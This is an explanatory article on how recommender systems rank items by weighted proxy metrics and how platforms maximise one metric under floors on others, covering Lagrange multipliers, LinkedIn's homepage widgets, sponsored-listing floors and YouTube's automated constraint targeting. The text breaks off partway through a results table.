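# Constrained Ranking Objectives in Recommender Systems and the Gaming of Proxy Metrics

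## How a recommender ranks items and what its metrics measure

A recommender system is software that picks a few items, such as posts, videos, songs, news stories or products, from a very large stock and ranks them for a particular user. Facebook's feed, the YouTube homepage and Google News all come from such systems. Ranking requires a number to sort items by, but the people who run a platform usually want several things from the ranking. They want users to like what they see and return tomorrow, advertisers to pay, and spam to stay out of sight. Platforms commonly maximise one quantity, the primary metric, while keeping others, the secondary metrics, above a floor or below a ceiling.

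Most of these quantities are proxy metrics, which the platform uses in place of something it cannot easily measure. Clicks, for example, are used as a proxy for satisfaction. A proxy metric can be gamed, meaning that it can be raised without a matching gain in what it stands for.

### From request to feed

X (formerly Twitter) is a convenient example because the company has published large parts of its ranking code, first in 2023 and in several versions since. When a user opens "For You", the app's default feed, the system first gathers candidate posts, because running the best prediction model on every post on the platform would take far too long. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that the 2025 version gathers about 1,700 candidates, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers, found by models of the user's interests. Simple filters then remove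 duplicates, posts the user has already seen and, in the 2025 version, every post more than 48 hours old.

Other platforms use much the same funnel. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a moderation step that removes forbidden material, followed by a candidate stage that cuts perhaps millions of items to about 500. The candidate stage often uses a small model that needs little compute and imitates the large model in the next stage. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training such systems, describes a funnel that starts with billions of items.

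The large model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each remaining candidate. The documentation that X (2026) published with its May 2026 code lists fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching the video and following the author, as well as muting, blocking and reporting. Such models learn from records of past behaviour. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute summarises their task as finding how similar users engaged with similar posts. The estimates are rough for any single person. According to the same essay, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts that most platforms recommend to them, and with a little over 5% on TikTok.

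The value model is the formula that turns the predictions into one score per item. On most platforms it is mainly a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight that the platform attaches to that action. Here is a value model with three terms and invented weights:

score = 1 × P(click) + 5 × P(share) − 20 × P(hide)

Take two posts, one with a tempting headline that annoys some readers, and a quieter one that people pass on to friends.

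| Post | P(click) | P(share) | P(hide) | Score | Score without the hide term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (tempting) | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| B (quieter) | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Post B ranks first. If the platform drops the hide term, post A overtakes it, even though the predictions haven't changed. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) rightly distinguishes the probabilities, which are forecasts and can be accurate or inaccurate, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each action is worth. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so doubling all three would leave the order unchanged. In the example, a share has five times the weight of a click, so one extra percentage point of predicted sharing makes up for five lost points of predicted clicking.

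X has changed its ranking weights over time. Li and Gao report that a reply had a weight of 13.5 in the 2023 version, compared with 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, and that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 release set all 30 ranking weights to a default of zero and omitted the production values, so outsiders could see which actions the system predicted but not which ones raised a post's score.

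A published weight is also easy to misread. In the August 2026 code, the weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will like or report an item, not its running counts of likes and reports. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of that code, traces the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes to dividing the size of the report weight (−234) by the like weight (0.5). Reports are very rare, so their predicted probability is tiny, and the term would have little effect without a huge weight.

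Some platforms set the weights by hand. Others personalise them, or let an algorithm search for the weights that do best on an overriding metric such as retention (whether users keep coming back). The formula also includes terms unrelated to the viewer's likely actions, such as a penalty on items that a classifier flags as coming from an "ad farm", a site that exists to show advertisements. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score, introduced in 2018, was the usual weighted sum, adjusted for how close the viewer was to the person posting.

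Sorting items by score is not enough, because items affect one another. Eight posts in a row from the same author make a dull feed even when each one scores well. A re-ranking stage therefore adjusts the list as a whole. In X's August 2026 code, on JOPR's reading, an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third keeps 43.75%, and no later post keeps less than 25%. YouTube has experimented with a rule that limits how many closely similar items can appear within every few positions. *SurvEval* (2026) takes a more formal approach. It values a list by multiplying the probability that the user scrolls to each position by the value of the item there, then adding up the results. After re-ranking, the system runs final checks for spam and violence, adds advertisements, and delivers the finished feed, which in X's case is about 35 posts.

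### Six classes of metric

Platforms track other kinds of quantities besides the predictions in the value model. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful classification. It reports on a daylong workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms. Much of what it reports rests on the participants' word or on leaked Facebook documents, so Facebook is overrepresented in the evidence, but the definitions do not depend on that evidence.

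| Class | What it is | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | An action by a user on an item | Click, like, comment, share, watch time |
| Retention | Whether a user keeps coming back | Daily or monthly active users, number of sessions |
| Quality metric | A score for an item that does not depend on the viewer | Clickbait, spam, toxicity or informativeness score |
| Item-level survey | A user's answer to a question about one specific item | "Is this post worth your time?" |
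| User-level survey | A user's answer about the platform as a whole, or about their own life and attitudes | Satisfaction with the feed, bullying in the past week, well-being |
| User control | A setting that changes what the user will see later | Follow, block, mute, "see less like this" |

Engagement is measured for each pairing of a user with an item, quality for each item alone, and retention for each user alone. Some "quality" metrics measure quality only loosely. A quality score may come from paid raters, a classifier trained on their ratings, or a hand-written rule. Some scores concern only where an item came from, such as Facebook's "click gap", which depends on how much traffic a website gets from outside Facebook.

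Cunningham and colleagues count a like as engagement, even though it may feel like an instruction to the system, because other people can see it and it does not directly set what appears next. Muting an account does directly set what appears next, so it is a control, and they class reporting an item as a control too. By that rule, the mute, block and report terms in X's value model are predictions about controls, which the model adds to its predictions about engagement.

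Surveys differ from both in who answers. Anyone can press a button at any time, and a small minority of users account for most presses. A platform shows a survey question to a random sample of users, which yields far fewer answers but from a more representative group. A question can also distinguish between interests that could lead to the same action. For example, someone who likes a photograph of a singer at the Grammys may care about the singer, the ceremony or the dress.

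### Four meanings of "maximise"

As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the common claim that a platform maximises engagement could refer to any of four levels in a company, and different metrics tend to matter most at each level.

A recommender's goals and metrics fall into four levels. The top level consists of goals for the whole company or a large team, such as daily active users, revenue, or perhaps the share of views that go to posts that break the rules. At the second level, a team may have a goal for the next six to twelve months, such as raising daily active users by a given amount through everything it ships in that time. The third level is the decision to launch a particular change, which usually depends on clicks, views and quality metrics over a week or two. The fourth level consists of the terms in the value model, such as the predicted probability of a click. When an executive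 denies that the company maximises engagement, this may therefore be true of its top-level goals but false of its value model.

The two middle levels depend on experiments. In an A/B test, the platform gives a changed system to randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest. Because the choice is random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the change. Facebook tested a roughly chronological feed this way in 2018. After 10 days, users who had it were spending 3% less time on the site, and the gap was still widening when the test ended. In similar three-month experiments in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

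A two-week launch test would miss most of a slow effect, so platforms use a holdout (some companies say "holdback"), a randomly chosen group that doesn't receive a change for months or years. For team goals at the second level, the platform compares users who received all of the team's new features with a holdout that received none. Twitter kept a group on a chronological feed from 2016 onwards, and in data published in 2022 that group was seeing about 38% fewer posts a day.

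A ranking change can have opposite effects on engagement in the short and long term. Facebook switched off many of its quality terms, chiefly those against clickbait and ad farms, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with views up by around 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and passed that of the holdout group. The early results alone would have given both companies a reason to drop quality adjustments that later increased engagement.

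Even a long holdout cannot detect the effect of creators changing their work, because it compares groups of users, while creators respond to how the platform ranks for everybody. If a new value model leads publishers to write angrier headlines, users in both groups will read them, and the comparison will show no difference.

### Why platforms rank by proxies

Even a company that wants retention has trouble ranking by it, because retention is hard to connect to a single ranking choice. Suppose a user sees 200 posts a day and quits the app after a month. Any of those 6,000 posts might have contributed, as might many other things, so nobody can say which posts caused the user to leave. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes the general point that platforms have no good way to connect such a small decision to its long-term effect.

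Satisfaction is also hard to use, because few people answer surveys and ranking changes barely affect their answers. When Facebook rebuilt its feed around meaningful social interactions, one of the largest changes in its history, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift average well-being or political polarisation by less than a twentieth of a standard deviation over one to six months. Only the largest platforms have enough users to detect effects that small, and even they could hardly do so for every change they try.

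Engagement has neither problem, because every post that appears on a screen produces a response within seconds, even if the user only scrolls past, and each response is tied to a specific post and user. This is the kind of data needed to train a prediction model. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Ziv Epstein, who led a Stanford study of X's feed, says that platforms use engagement as their main measure of interest because it is easy to measure.

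Engagement is also a reasonable proxy, at least for retention. The workshop's participants reported that users with chronological feeds come back less often, and that the effect lasts for months or years. (The comparison somewhat overstates how good a proxy engagement is, since the ordinary feed in those experiments also includes quality terms and other components.) How much each action should count remains uncertain. To find the weights that maximise retention, a platform would need many large, long experiments, and it can try only a small part of the possible combinations. Platforms have plenty of past data, but users who comment a lot differ from users who don't in ways that no statistical correction reliably removes. So the weights rest partly on rules of thumb. One that the workshop's participants shared is that actions that take more effort indicate more value, so a long comment predicts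 retention better than a short one, and time spent watching is more informative than a view alone.

Retention is itself a stand-in. It records that people came back, which is not quite the same as their being glad they did.

Goodhart's law holds that once a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. For example, until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and creators responded with lurid thumbnails that had little to do with the videos. YouTube then switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell in the short term, but more people came back over the longer term.

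## Maximising one metric under bounds on others

A platform that ranks by both clicks and watch time, as YouTube began to do in 2012, must trade one off against the other. It can decide how many minutes of watch time a click is worth and set a weight in the value model accordingly, or it can set a minimum number of clicks and maximise watch time subject to that floor. The floor also changes the ranking by adding a weight to the score, but the optimisation determines the size of that weight. The two methods differ mainly in what the platform must know beforehand and in what happens when conditions change.

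### Click shaping at Yahoo

Around 2010, Yahoo used software to choose articles for the main box of its front page from a pool of 30 to 50 that editors supplied. The software was designed to maximise clicks. In *Recommender Systems*, a lecture on this work, Agarwal (2011) gives an example of why that goal was too narrow. Suppose visitors click one article 5% of the time, and each click later brings the company 5 units of value, such as reading time or advertising revenue. They click another article 4.9% of the time, and each click brings 10 units. Over 1,000 visits, the second article gets 49 clicks instead of 50 but brings 490 units of value instead of 250.

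Agarwal, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Click shaping to optimize multiple objectives*, proposed choosing front-page links based on both the clicks they get and what visitors do afterwards. They divided visitors into segments and calculated what share of each segment's visits each article should get. The lecture describes two versions, one with fixed weights and one with constraints, and a schedule that re-solved the problem every ten minutes. The tests used recorded Yahoo data. A sequel, *Personalized click shaping through lagrangian duality for online recommendation* (2012), replaced the few segments with individual users and did significantly better on recorded data. It relied on Lagrangian duality, a mathematical shortcut that later systems also use.

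### The formal problem and a small example

Let xᵢⱼ be the serving probability, which is the chance that the system shows item j on visit i. Let uᵢⱼ be the amount of the primary metric that the system predicts from showing it, and sᵢⱼ the predicted amount of the secondary metric. With a floor of C on the secondary metric, the problem is:

maximise Σ xᵢⱼuᵢⱼ

subject to Σ xᵢⱼsᵢⱼ ≥ C

with every xᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and, for each visit, probabilities that add up to 1

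Each additional secondary metric adds another line like the second. A ceiling is written the same way, with the signs reversed. This is a linear program because the unknowns appear only in weighted sums. *AgenticRecTune* (2026), a recent paper on tuning recommenders with AI agents, also maximises primary metrics while keeping secondary ones above a baseline.

For example, a site might have two articles. Article A averages 0.10 clicks and 0.20 minutes of reading per showing, while article B averages 0.06 clicks and 0.50 minutes. Its operators want to maximise reading time while averaging at least 0.09 clicks per showing.

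Showing only B would give the most reading time, but its 0.06 clicks per showing is below the floor of 0.09. If the site shows A a fraction a of the time, it gets 0.06 + 0.04a clicks per showing, which reaches 0.09 when a is 0.75. Reading time is 0.50 − 0.30a minutes per showing, so the site should show A only as often as the floor requires. The best plan is 75% A and 25% B, which gives 0.275 minutes per showing.

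Moving one showing from B to A gains 0.04 clicks and loses 0.30 minutes of reading, so each extra click loses 0.30 / 0.04 = 7.5 minutes. This is the floor's Lagrange multiplier, which economists call its "shadow price". If the site raised the floor from 0.09 to 0.091, it would lose 0.0075 minutes per showing. A floor of 0.05 would not reduce reading time, because B meets it alone. Such a floor is slack and has a multiplier of zero, while a floor that changes the plan, like the one at 0.09, is binding.

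### How a bound becomes a weight

The standard way to solve the problem is to remove the floor and charge for missing it. The Lagrangian is the primary metric plus a price, λ, for every unit by which the secondary metric exceeds its floor:

L = Σ xᵢⱼuᵢⱼ + λ(Σ xᵢⱼsᵢⱼ − C)

A plan that falls short of the floor pays λ per missing unit, and a plan that overshoots earns λ per extra unit. Collecting the terms that contain x gives:

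L = Σ xᵢⱼ(uᵢⱼ + λsᵢⱼ) − λC

The last term is the same for every ranking, so for a given λ the system maximises L by showing, on each visit, the item with the highest uᵢⱼ + λsᵢⱼ. This is an ordinary value model with a weight of 1 on the primary metric and λ on the secondary one.

For a given λ ≥ 0, g(λ) is the highest value that L can reach. It is an upper limit on the true answer, because the best plan that respects the floor is still available and L adds zero or more to its value. The right λ is the one that gives the lowest limit. In a linear program with an optimal solution, that limit equals the true answer, a result called strong duality.

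| Price per click, λ (minutes) | Score of A | Score of B | Article shown | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | B | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | B | 0.350 |
| 7.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Either | 0.275 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.10 | A | 0.300 |

The limit g is lowest at 7.5 minutes per click, where both articles score 0.95 and g equals the best plan's reading time of 0.275 minutes. The site shows only B below this value, which misses the click floor, and only A above it, which gives up more reading time than the floor requires.

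### A few multipliers for millions of users

A site with 100 million users and ten items would have to find a billion serving probabilities if it solved for them directly, and new users would arrive before it finished. It can instead solve for the multipliers, one for each bound. Once these are fixed, the system can choose what to show each user separately, because each user's scores depend only on that user's predictions and the shared multipliers.

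This lets engineers split the computation into an offline step and an online step. Basu, Saha and Chatterjee (2016) describe this approach in *Large scale multi-objective optimization*, drawing on their work at LinkedIn. Offline, engineers solve the problem for a random sample of users and keep only the multipliers. When a user visits, the server adds the multipliers to that user's scores and picks an item, even if the user was not in the sample.

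The multiplier alone does not recover the plan, as the table shows. At 7.5 the articles' scores tie, so they don't determine the plan's split, which shows A three times out of four. At 7.4 the server would show B to everyone, and at 7.6 it would show A to everyone.

LinkedIn's remedy was a quadratic term. It subtracts from the objective a penalty of (γ/2)Σ(xᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)², where q is some default plan, such as showing all items equally often, and γ is a small constant. The penalty grows as the plan moves away from the default, so the serving probabilities now shift smoothly with the scores instead of jumping from 0 to 1. With two articles and an even default, the rule becomes:

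share of A = 0.5 + (score of A − score of B) / 2γ

with the result cut off at 0 and 1. If γ is 0.1, the multiplier that satisfies the floor is 8.75. A then scores 1.075 and B scores 1.025, and the rule gives A exactly 75%. If γ is 0.01, the multiplier is 7.625, closer to the original 7.5. The price of a small γ is sensitivity. An error of 0.1 in the multiplier moves A's share by 2 percentage points when γ is 0.1, and by 20 points when γ is 0.01. Errors of this kind are unavoidable when the multipliers come from a sample.

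### LinkedIn's homepage widgets

LinkedIn applied the method to the most prominent spot on its homepage, which had room for one promotional widget chosen from about ten. One widget asked users to import their address books, another to endorse a contact's skills, and others suggested people to connect with or news channels to follow. Hand-written rules ranked the widgets in the same order for every user. In *Constrained Optimization for Homepage Relevance* (2015), Agarwal, Chatterjee and colleagues set out to replace these rules with predictions of what each user would click.

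Maximising clicks alone would have favoured endorsements, which got many clicks, over address-book imports, which got few but mattered more to the company's growth. The team first asked product managers and executives how much a click on each widget was worth compared with the others. They found it easier to say what mix of traffic they wanted. The old rules already produced a mix that the business accepted, so the team used it to set a floor on each widget's impressions, where an impression is one showing to one user. A widget might have to keep at least 95% of its current impressions.

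Some floors applied to impressions and others to clicks. The two kinds enter the score differently. Leaving out the quadratic term, the score of widget j for user i is:

μⱼ + (1 + ξⱼ)pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is the predicted probability of a click, μⱼ is the multiplier for the widget's impression floor, and ξⱼ is the multiplier for its click floor. The impression floor gives the widget the same bonus with every user, while the click floor gives it a bonus proportional to pᵢⱼ, which is largest with the users most likely to click.

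To find the multipliers, the team drew 100 random samples of 300 observations each, solved the problem for every sample in 10 to 15 minutes, and averaged the results. In March 2014 it tested three versions on active users for ten days against the old rules. The first version did not personalise the mix and gave each widget a fixed weight, chosen to reproduce the old distribution of impressions. The second used impression floors, and the third added click floors and dropped some impression floors. The team hid the widgets' names. The widget labelled W4 had a low click rate and was supposed to get 52% of impressions.

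| Version | All clicks | Clicks per impression | W4's share of impressions | W4's clicks per impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight per widget | +46.3% | +36.6% | 57.4% | +16% |
| Impression floors | +54.8% | +43.8% | 69.2% | −13% |
| Click floors added | +63.4% | +51.3% | 63.6% | +24% |

The gains over the old rules are large, but those rules did not personalise anything, so much of the improvement probably comes from the click predictions. The differences between the three versions are better evidence of the floors' effect.

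With impression floors, W4 got more than its required share of impressions, but users clicked it less often than before. The team suspected that the system was meeting the floor by showing W4 mainly to people who rarely clicked anything, and showing the popular widget W5 to people who clicked more. It divided users by how much they had clicked in January and February and confirmed this. A uniform bonus changes which widget is shown most easily for users who are unlikely to click any of them, because the switch loses few clicks. The click floor corrected the problem because impressions without clicks don't count towards it.

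Not every floor was met. W2's floor was 8% of impressions, but it received between 5.1% and 6.1% in the three versions. W3's floor was 7%, but it received between 2.4% and 3.1%, and its clicks fell by 61% in the version with click floors. The services behind these two widgets often returned nothing to show, and the offline calculation did not account for this or for a "cool-off" rule that hid a widget from anyone who had seen it too often. In May 2014 the team ran a second test on people who had visited at most once in 30 days and so rarely triggered the cool-off rule. The only floor was 90% of impressions for three introductory widgets combined. They received 89.8%, and clicks rose by 29.1%. LinkedIn then used the system for all of its traffic.

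The same mathematics extends to a feed, which has many slots. Basu, Chatterjee and Saha (2016), in *Constrained Multi-Slot Optimization for Ranking Recommendations*, maximise clicks subject to minimums for advertising revenue and for impressions of chosen kinds of post. Their solution gives a probability for each item in each slot. The server builds the feed by drawing an item for each slot from these probabilities, and draws again if the item is already in the list. This is quick, but discarding repeats changes the probabilities in the later slots.

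### Where bounds and fixed weights part

Since a floor acts as a weight on its metric, a platform could copy the multipliers into its value model and drop the floors. If the users and items are the same and serving probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, this gives the same plan apart from ties. Conversely, any plan that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights also maximises the first metric when the floors on the other metrics are set at the values that plan achieves.

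The general condition is convexity, which here means that any mixture of two allowed plans is also allowed. *Multi-layer graph analysis for dynamic social networks* (2013), from a neighbouring field, states that weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front in convex problems but miss part of it in others. The Pareto front is the set of plans on which no metric can rise unless another falls.

Ranking is no longer a convex problem when the system is not allowed to randomise. Add to the example an article C with 0.09 clicks and 0.25 minutes per showing, and suppose the site must show everyone the same article. With a floor of 0.09 clicks, C is the right choice, because B breaks the floor and A gives only 0.20 minutes. But no fixed weight selects C, because it outscores A only if a click is worth less than 5 minutes and outscores B only if a click is worth more than 8.3. This matters less on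 a large platform, which could meet the floor on average by showing A to three-quarters of its readers and B to the rest. It matters more when every list must meet the floor.

Even the correct multiplier can allow the wrong ranking when there is a tie. Tkachenko, Dhaouadi and Jedidi (2022), in *Scaling up Ranking under Constraints for Live Recommendations*, construct a case with four items and four positions, in which a floor can be met only if the third item comes first. The optimisation returns a multiplier of 4. With that multiplier, the ranking that meets the floor has a total score of 14, but so does a ranking that puts the third item third and violates the floor. They suggest making every multiplier slightly larger, by perhaps one part in ten thousand, which often breaks ties in favour of rankings that satisfy the bound.

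The most important practical difference appears when traffic changes. Suppose that people read B for 0.60 minutes at weekends instead of 0.50, while everything else stays the same. A site with a fixed weight of 7.5 now scores B at 1.05 and A at 0.95, so it shows B to everyone and clicks fall to 0.06 per showing. A site with a floor keeps the 75–25 split and its 0.09 clicks per showing, and its multiplier rises to 10.

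Which site has done better depends on why it wanted the clicks. If a click is worth 7.5 minutes, the fixed weight is right, and the floor makes the site give up 10 minutes for a click worth 7.5. If the site needs a certain volume of clicks, perhaps because another team depends on the traffic, the floor is right. A weight therefore suits a platform that knows what the secondary metric is worth. LinkedIn's managers instead knew how much of it was enough, so a bound suited them better.

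Many systems combine weighting with constraints by adjusting the weights in the value model to hold a metric steady. KDnuggets' *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn's Feed Ranking* (2020) describes a "click weight" in LinkedIn's feed that shifts the balance between articles or job advertisements that people only click (passive use) and posts that they discuss. LinkedIn chose to hold passive use constant. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google system that makes such adjustments automatically.

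Bounds can also save work during development. Momma, Bagheri Garakani and Sun (2019), in *Multi-objective Relevance Ranking*, built them into the training of a product-search model at Amazon. The model's main task was to rank highly the products that customers would buy, and it had four further objectives, such as product quality and extra benefits for certain customers. During training, the multiplier of each unmet bound rises a little at every step and drops to zero when the model satisfies the bound. An engineer who tuned weights by hand, trying ten values for each of four objectives, would have 10,000 combinations to test. Momma and colleagues report that the work of finding suitable bounds grows only in proportion to the number of bounds.

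### Averages and individuals

The floors so far have applied to averages over all users, which can hide differences between users. Suppose the two-article site has two readers. Nina behaves as in the original example. Omar clicks as she does but reads B for only 0.30 minutes. Each click given up adds 7.5 minutes of reading for Nina and 2.5 for Omar.

| Floor of 0.09 clicks | Nina's share of B | Omar's share of B | Nina's clicks | Omar's clicks | Average minutes |
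|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the average | 50% | 0% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.275 |
| On each reader | 25% | 25% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.250 |

A floor on average clicks always allows at least as much of the primary metric as the same floor applied to each user, because the site can give up clicks where keeping them would most reduce that metric. Some users then fall below the floor. This doesn't matter if clicks are just a source of traffic, but it does if the bound is a limit on complaints or on emails per person, because the average can stay within the limit while one user receives most of the emails.

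Setting bounds for each user brings back the difficulty that the multipliers had removed, because each user then has their own multiplier. At LinkedIn, Basu, Saha and Chatterjee still compute the shared multipliers from a sample, then solve a small extra problem for each user with that user's own limits, such as a maximum number of messages. They also cut the sampling variance of the shared multipliers by two orders of magnitude by adjusting each sample so that its averages match those of the full data. Tkachenko and colleagues avoid solving any problem when a user visits. They calculate multipliers offline for some users and train a model to predict everyone else's from their characteristics, so the whole ranking takes less than 50 milliseconds.

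Advertising often needs rules that hold for every list, not just on average. *Constraint-Aware Generative Re-ranking for Multi-Objective Optimization in Advertising Feeds* (2026) describes a feed with over a billion requests a day. The software builds each list one item at a time and considers only choices that keep within the rules, so no list can break them.

### A floor for every visit: sponsored listings

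*The Power of Linear Programming in Sponsored Listings Ranking* (Lu, Zhang and Zhu, 2024) reports the largest published comparison of a floor with a tuned weight, using data from an unnamed online marketplace. When a customer opens a product's page, the marketplace shows a list of sponsored items from other sellers. If the customer buys one, the marketplace earns a commission of 3% to 15% of the price, plus an advertising fee the seller offered. Ranking by expected revenue alone would push up expensive items with high fees, whether or not customers wanted them.

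The existing system ranked items by a fixed formula:

purchase probability × price × (commission rate + w × advertising rate)

Engineers had been tuning the weight w since 2020. The new system maximised expected revenue subject to a floor on relevance. It measured relevance by the predicted purchase probabilities of the items in the list, giving more weight to the top positions. On each visit it calculated the highest relevance that any ranking of the available items could reach, and set the floor at 90% or 95% of that maximum.

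The server finds the multiplier during the visit. It first ranks by revenue alone and stops if that list meets the relevance floor. Otherwise it adds μ times the purchase probability to each item's score, starting with μ = 1 and doubling it until the list meets the floor. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the last value that failed and the first that worked, and takes the upper end of the remaining interval. That value always meets the floor, so the method needs no quadratic term. In simulations with 500 items and 50 positions, this took about a hundredth of a second, well within the marketplace's limit of a tenth, and the lists came within 0.05% of the best possible revenue. With only 50 items and 10 positions the gap was 0.83%, because a short list offers fewer ways to meet the floor exactly.

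The marketplace ran an A/B test on its desktop site in four countries for 19 days in April and May 2022. It split 32 million customers, who made 329 million visits, into three groups of almost equal size. The table shows the change per customer relative to the old formula, with p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the systems were equally good.

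| Metric | 95% floor | 90% floor |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace revenue | +0.81% (0.32) | +1.80% (below 0.03) |
| Purchases | +3.22% (below 0.001) | +1.55% (below 0.001) |
| Value of goods sold | +2.96% (below 0.001) | +1.39% (0.11) |
| Average price paid | −0.23% | −0.20% |

Both floors led to more purchases, and neither did so by steering customers to more expensive goods. The looser floor brought in more revenue and the stricter one more sales, as the design would predict. However, the revenue gain under the stricter floor could easily be due to chance, and so could the rise in the value of goods sold under the looser floor, which Lu and colleagues still include among their headline results.

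The old formula evidently left room for improvement on both sides of the trade-off. It is less clear that the floor itself caused the improvement, because the old formula counted a purchase only for the money it brought in, while the new score also adds μ times the purchase probability, whatever the price. The experiment did not include a third system with that extra term and a fixed μ, which would have shown how much the marketplace gained from recalculating μ on every visit.

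A second test in September 2022 compared floors of 75%, 80%, 85% and 90% on 17.9 million customers. The 90% floor led to 1.24% more purchases than the 75% floor, a clear difference. Revenue was 1.19% lower, with a p-value of 0.12, so a decrease is plausible but its size is uncertain. The marketplace adopted the new system in January 2023.

A floor on each visit cannot enforce limits that span a whole day, such as a seller's stock, so for these Lu and colleagues return to multipliers calculated offline. They set up a single optimisation problem from one day's records, with stock limits and revenue targets for 5,408 sellers. It had 266 million unknowns and 26 million constraints, and the fastest solver took about seven and a half hours. The resulting multipliers would then add a bonus or penalty for each seller to the live score, based on an earlier day's traffic.

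## Setting bounds and keeping them in a live system

Companies usually set a floor at the metric's current value, minus a tolerance. Examples are LinkedIn's floor of 95% of a widget's current impressions and launch rules that let a metric fall by a fraction of a per cent. This is convenient because nobody has to work out how many likes or comments a platform ought to have, but it also preserves whatever was wrong with the old ranking. If half of a site's clicks come from misleading headlines, a floor at 95% of current clicks protects most of those clicks.

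Keeping a metric at its floor takes more work than choosing the floor, because a fixed weight can stop meeting the floor when the platform's models or users' behaviour change. Suppose a video platform ranks by predicted satisfaction plus 3 times the predicted probability of a like. Video A has a predicted satisfaction of 0.50 and a like probability of 0.10, while video B has 0.60 and 0.05. A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.75, so A ranks first. Engineers then install a new satisfaction model that spreads its predictions further apart, giving A 0.45 and B 0.65. Now B scores 0.80 and A scores 0.75. Likes fall, although neither users' tastes nor the weight has changed. The weight would have to exceed 4 to rank A first again.

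Such shifts can be large. In *Learned Ranking Function*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024) report that one change of model architecture at YouTube moved a secondary metric by 13.15% while the weights stayed fixed. Chang and colleagues report that even routine retraining, with no other change, typically moves one of YouTube's secondary metrics by 0.8%. Engineers therefore had to search for new weights whenever they tried something, and couldn't interpret their experiments properly until they did. If a new model raises satisfaction while likes fall, the gain may come from better predictions, or only from giving likes less influence, which the old model could have done too.

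### Automated Constraint Targeting

YouTube's Automated Constraint Targeting (ACT) recalculates the weights on a regular schedule, for example daily. It does so for the production system and separately for every experimental version, so that all of them meet the same floors. The problem it solves is:

minimise w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²

subject to Sᵢ(W) ≥ εᵢ for every secondary metric i

Here W is the set of weights, Sᵢ(W) is the value of metric i when the system ranks with those weights, and εᵢ is that metric's floor. When every weight is zero, the system ranks by its original scores.

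ACT estimates Sᵢ(W) without a live test for each candidate set of weights, so it requires data on how users respond to videos that the current ranking would not have chosen. Ordinary logs would be misleading because they mainly record responses to videos that the current ranking favours. On a small fraction of requests, YouTube therefore picks two videos at random from the candidates and shows both in prominent positions. Shuffling entire lists would give richer data but make the recommendations much worse for the users who received them.

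Each experimental version then scores the recorded pairs with its own models. In every pair, the video with the higher score is the winner, and the estimate of a metric is its average over the winners. If the metric is likes per impression, the estimate is simply the share of winners that users liked. Here are four invented pairs, in which the score is the original score plus w times the predicted probability of a like:

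| Pair | Original scores | Predicted like probability | Did the user like it? | Winner at w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 0.7, B 0.6 | A 0.1, B 0.3 | B only | A | B | B | B |
| 2 | A 0.8, B 0.5 | A 0.2, B 0.1 | A only | A | A | A | A |
| 3 | A 0.9, B 0.4 | A 0.1, B 0.3 | B only | A | A | A | B |
| 4 | A 0.6, B 0.4 | A 0.1, B 0.1 | Neither | A | A | A | A |
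| Share of winners liked | | | | 25% | 50% | 50% | 75% |

With a floor of 50%, weights of 1, 2 and 3 all qualify, and ACT selects 1. If the original scores had already met the floor, it would have selected a weight of 0.

Trying evenly spaced values in this way is called a grid search. With ten values for each of six weights, it would have to test a million combinations. The general version of ACT therefore divides the metrics into small groups and searches one group at a time while holding the other weights constant. Three groups of two would need only 300 combinations. The production version tunes one metric at a time. Chang and colleagues justify this by the low correlation between YouTube's guarded metrics, and found that reversing the order for two of them left the first metric's weight unchanged. Tuning metrics separately is riskier when they interact, because the published algorithm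 checks only the floors of the group it is tuning, so a weight it sets later could push an earlier metric back below its floor.

ACT looks for the smallest weights that meet the floors, rather than maximising the primary metric directly. The reasoning is that the original scores already serve the primary metric, so the ranking should stay close to them. With one secondary metric, this amounts to finding the Lagrange multiplier if the original score is the predicted primary metric. With several, the smallest weights may not be the ones that reduce the primary metric least. Suppose likes and comments tend to rise together, only comments are below their floor, and a weight of 6 on comments alone would bring them up to it. Weights of 3 on likes and 4 on comments might do the same. The sums of squares are 36 and 25, so a joint search picks the second solution, even if the first would reduce satisfaction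 less.

Chang and colleagues tested the system with a version of the production model that they knew would lower a secondary metric, and ran it live to compare a fixed weight with ACT. They did this for two metrics: S₁, a property of videos that they do not name, and S₂, which governs the ranking of different formats. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Metric | Change with a fixed weight | Change with ACT |
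|---|---|---|
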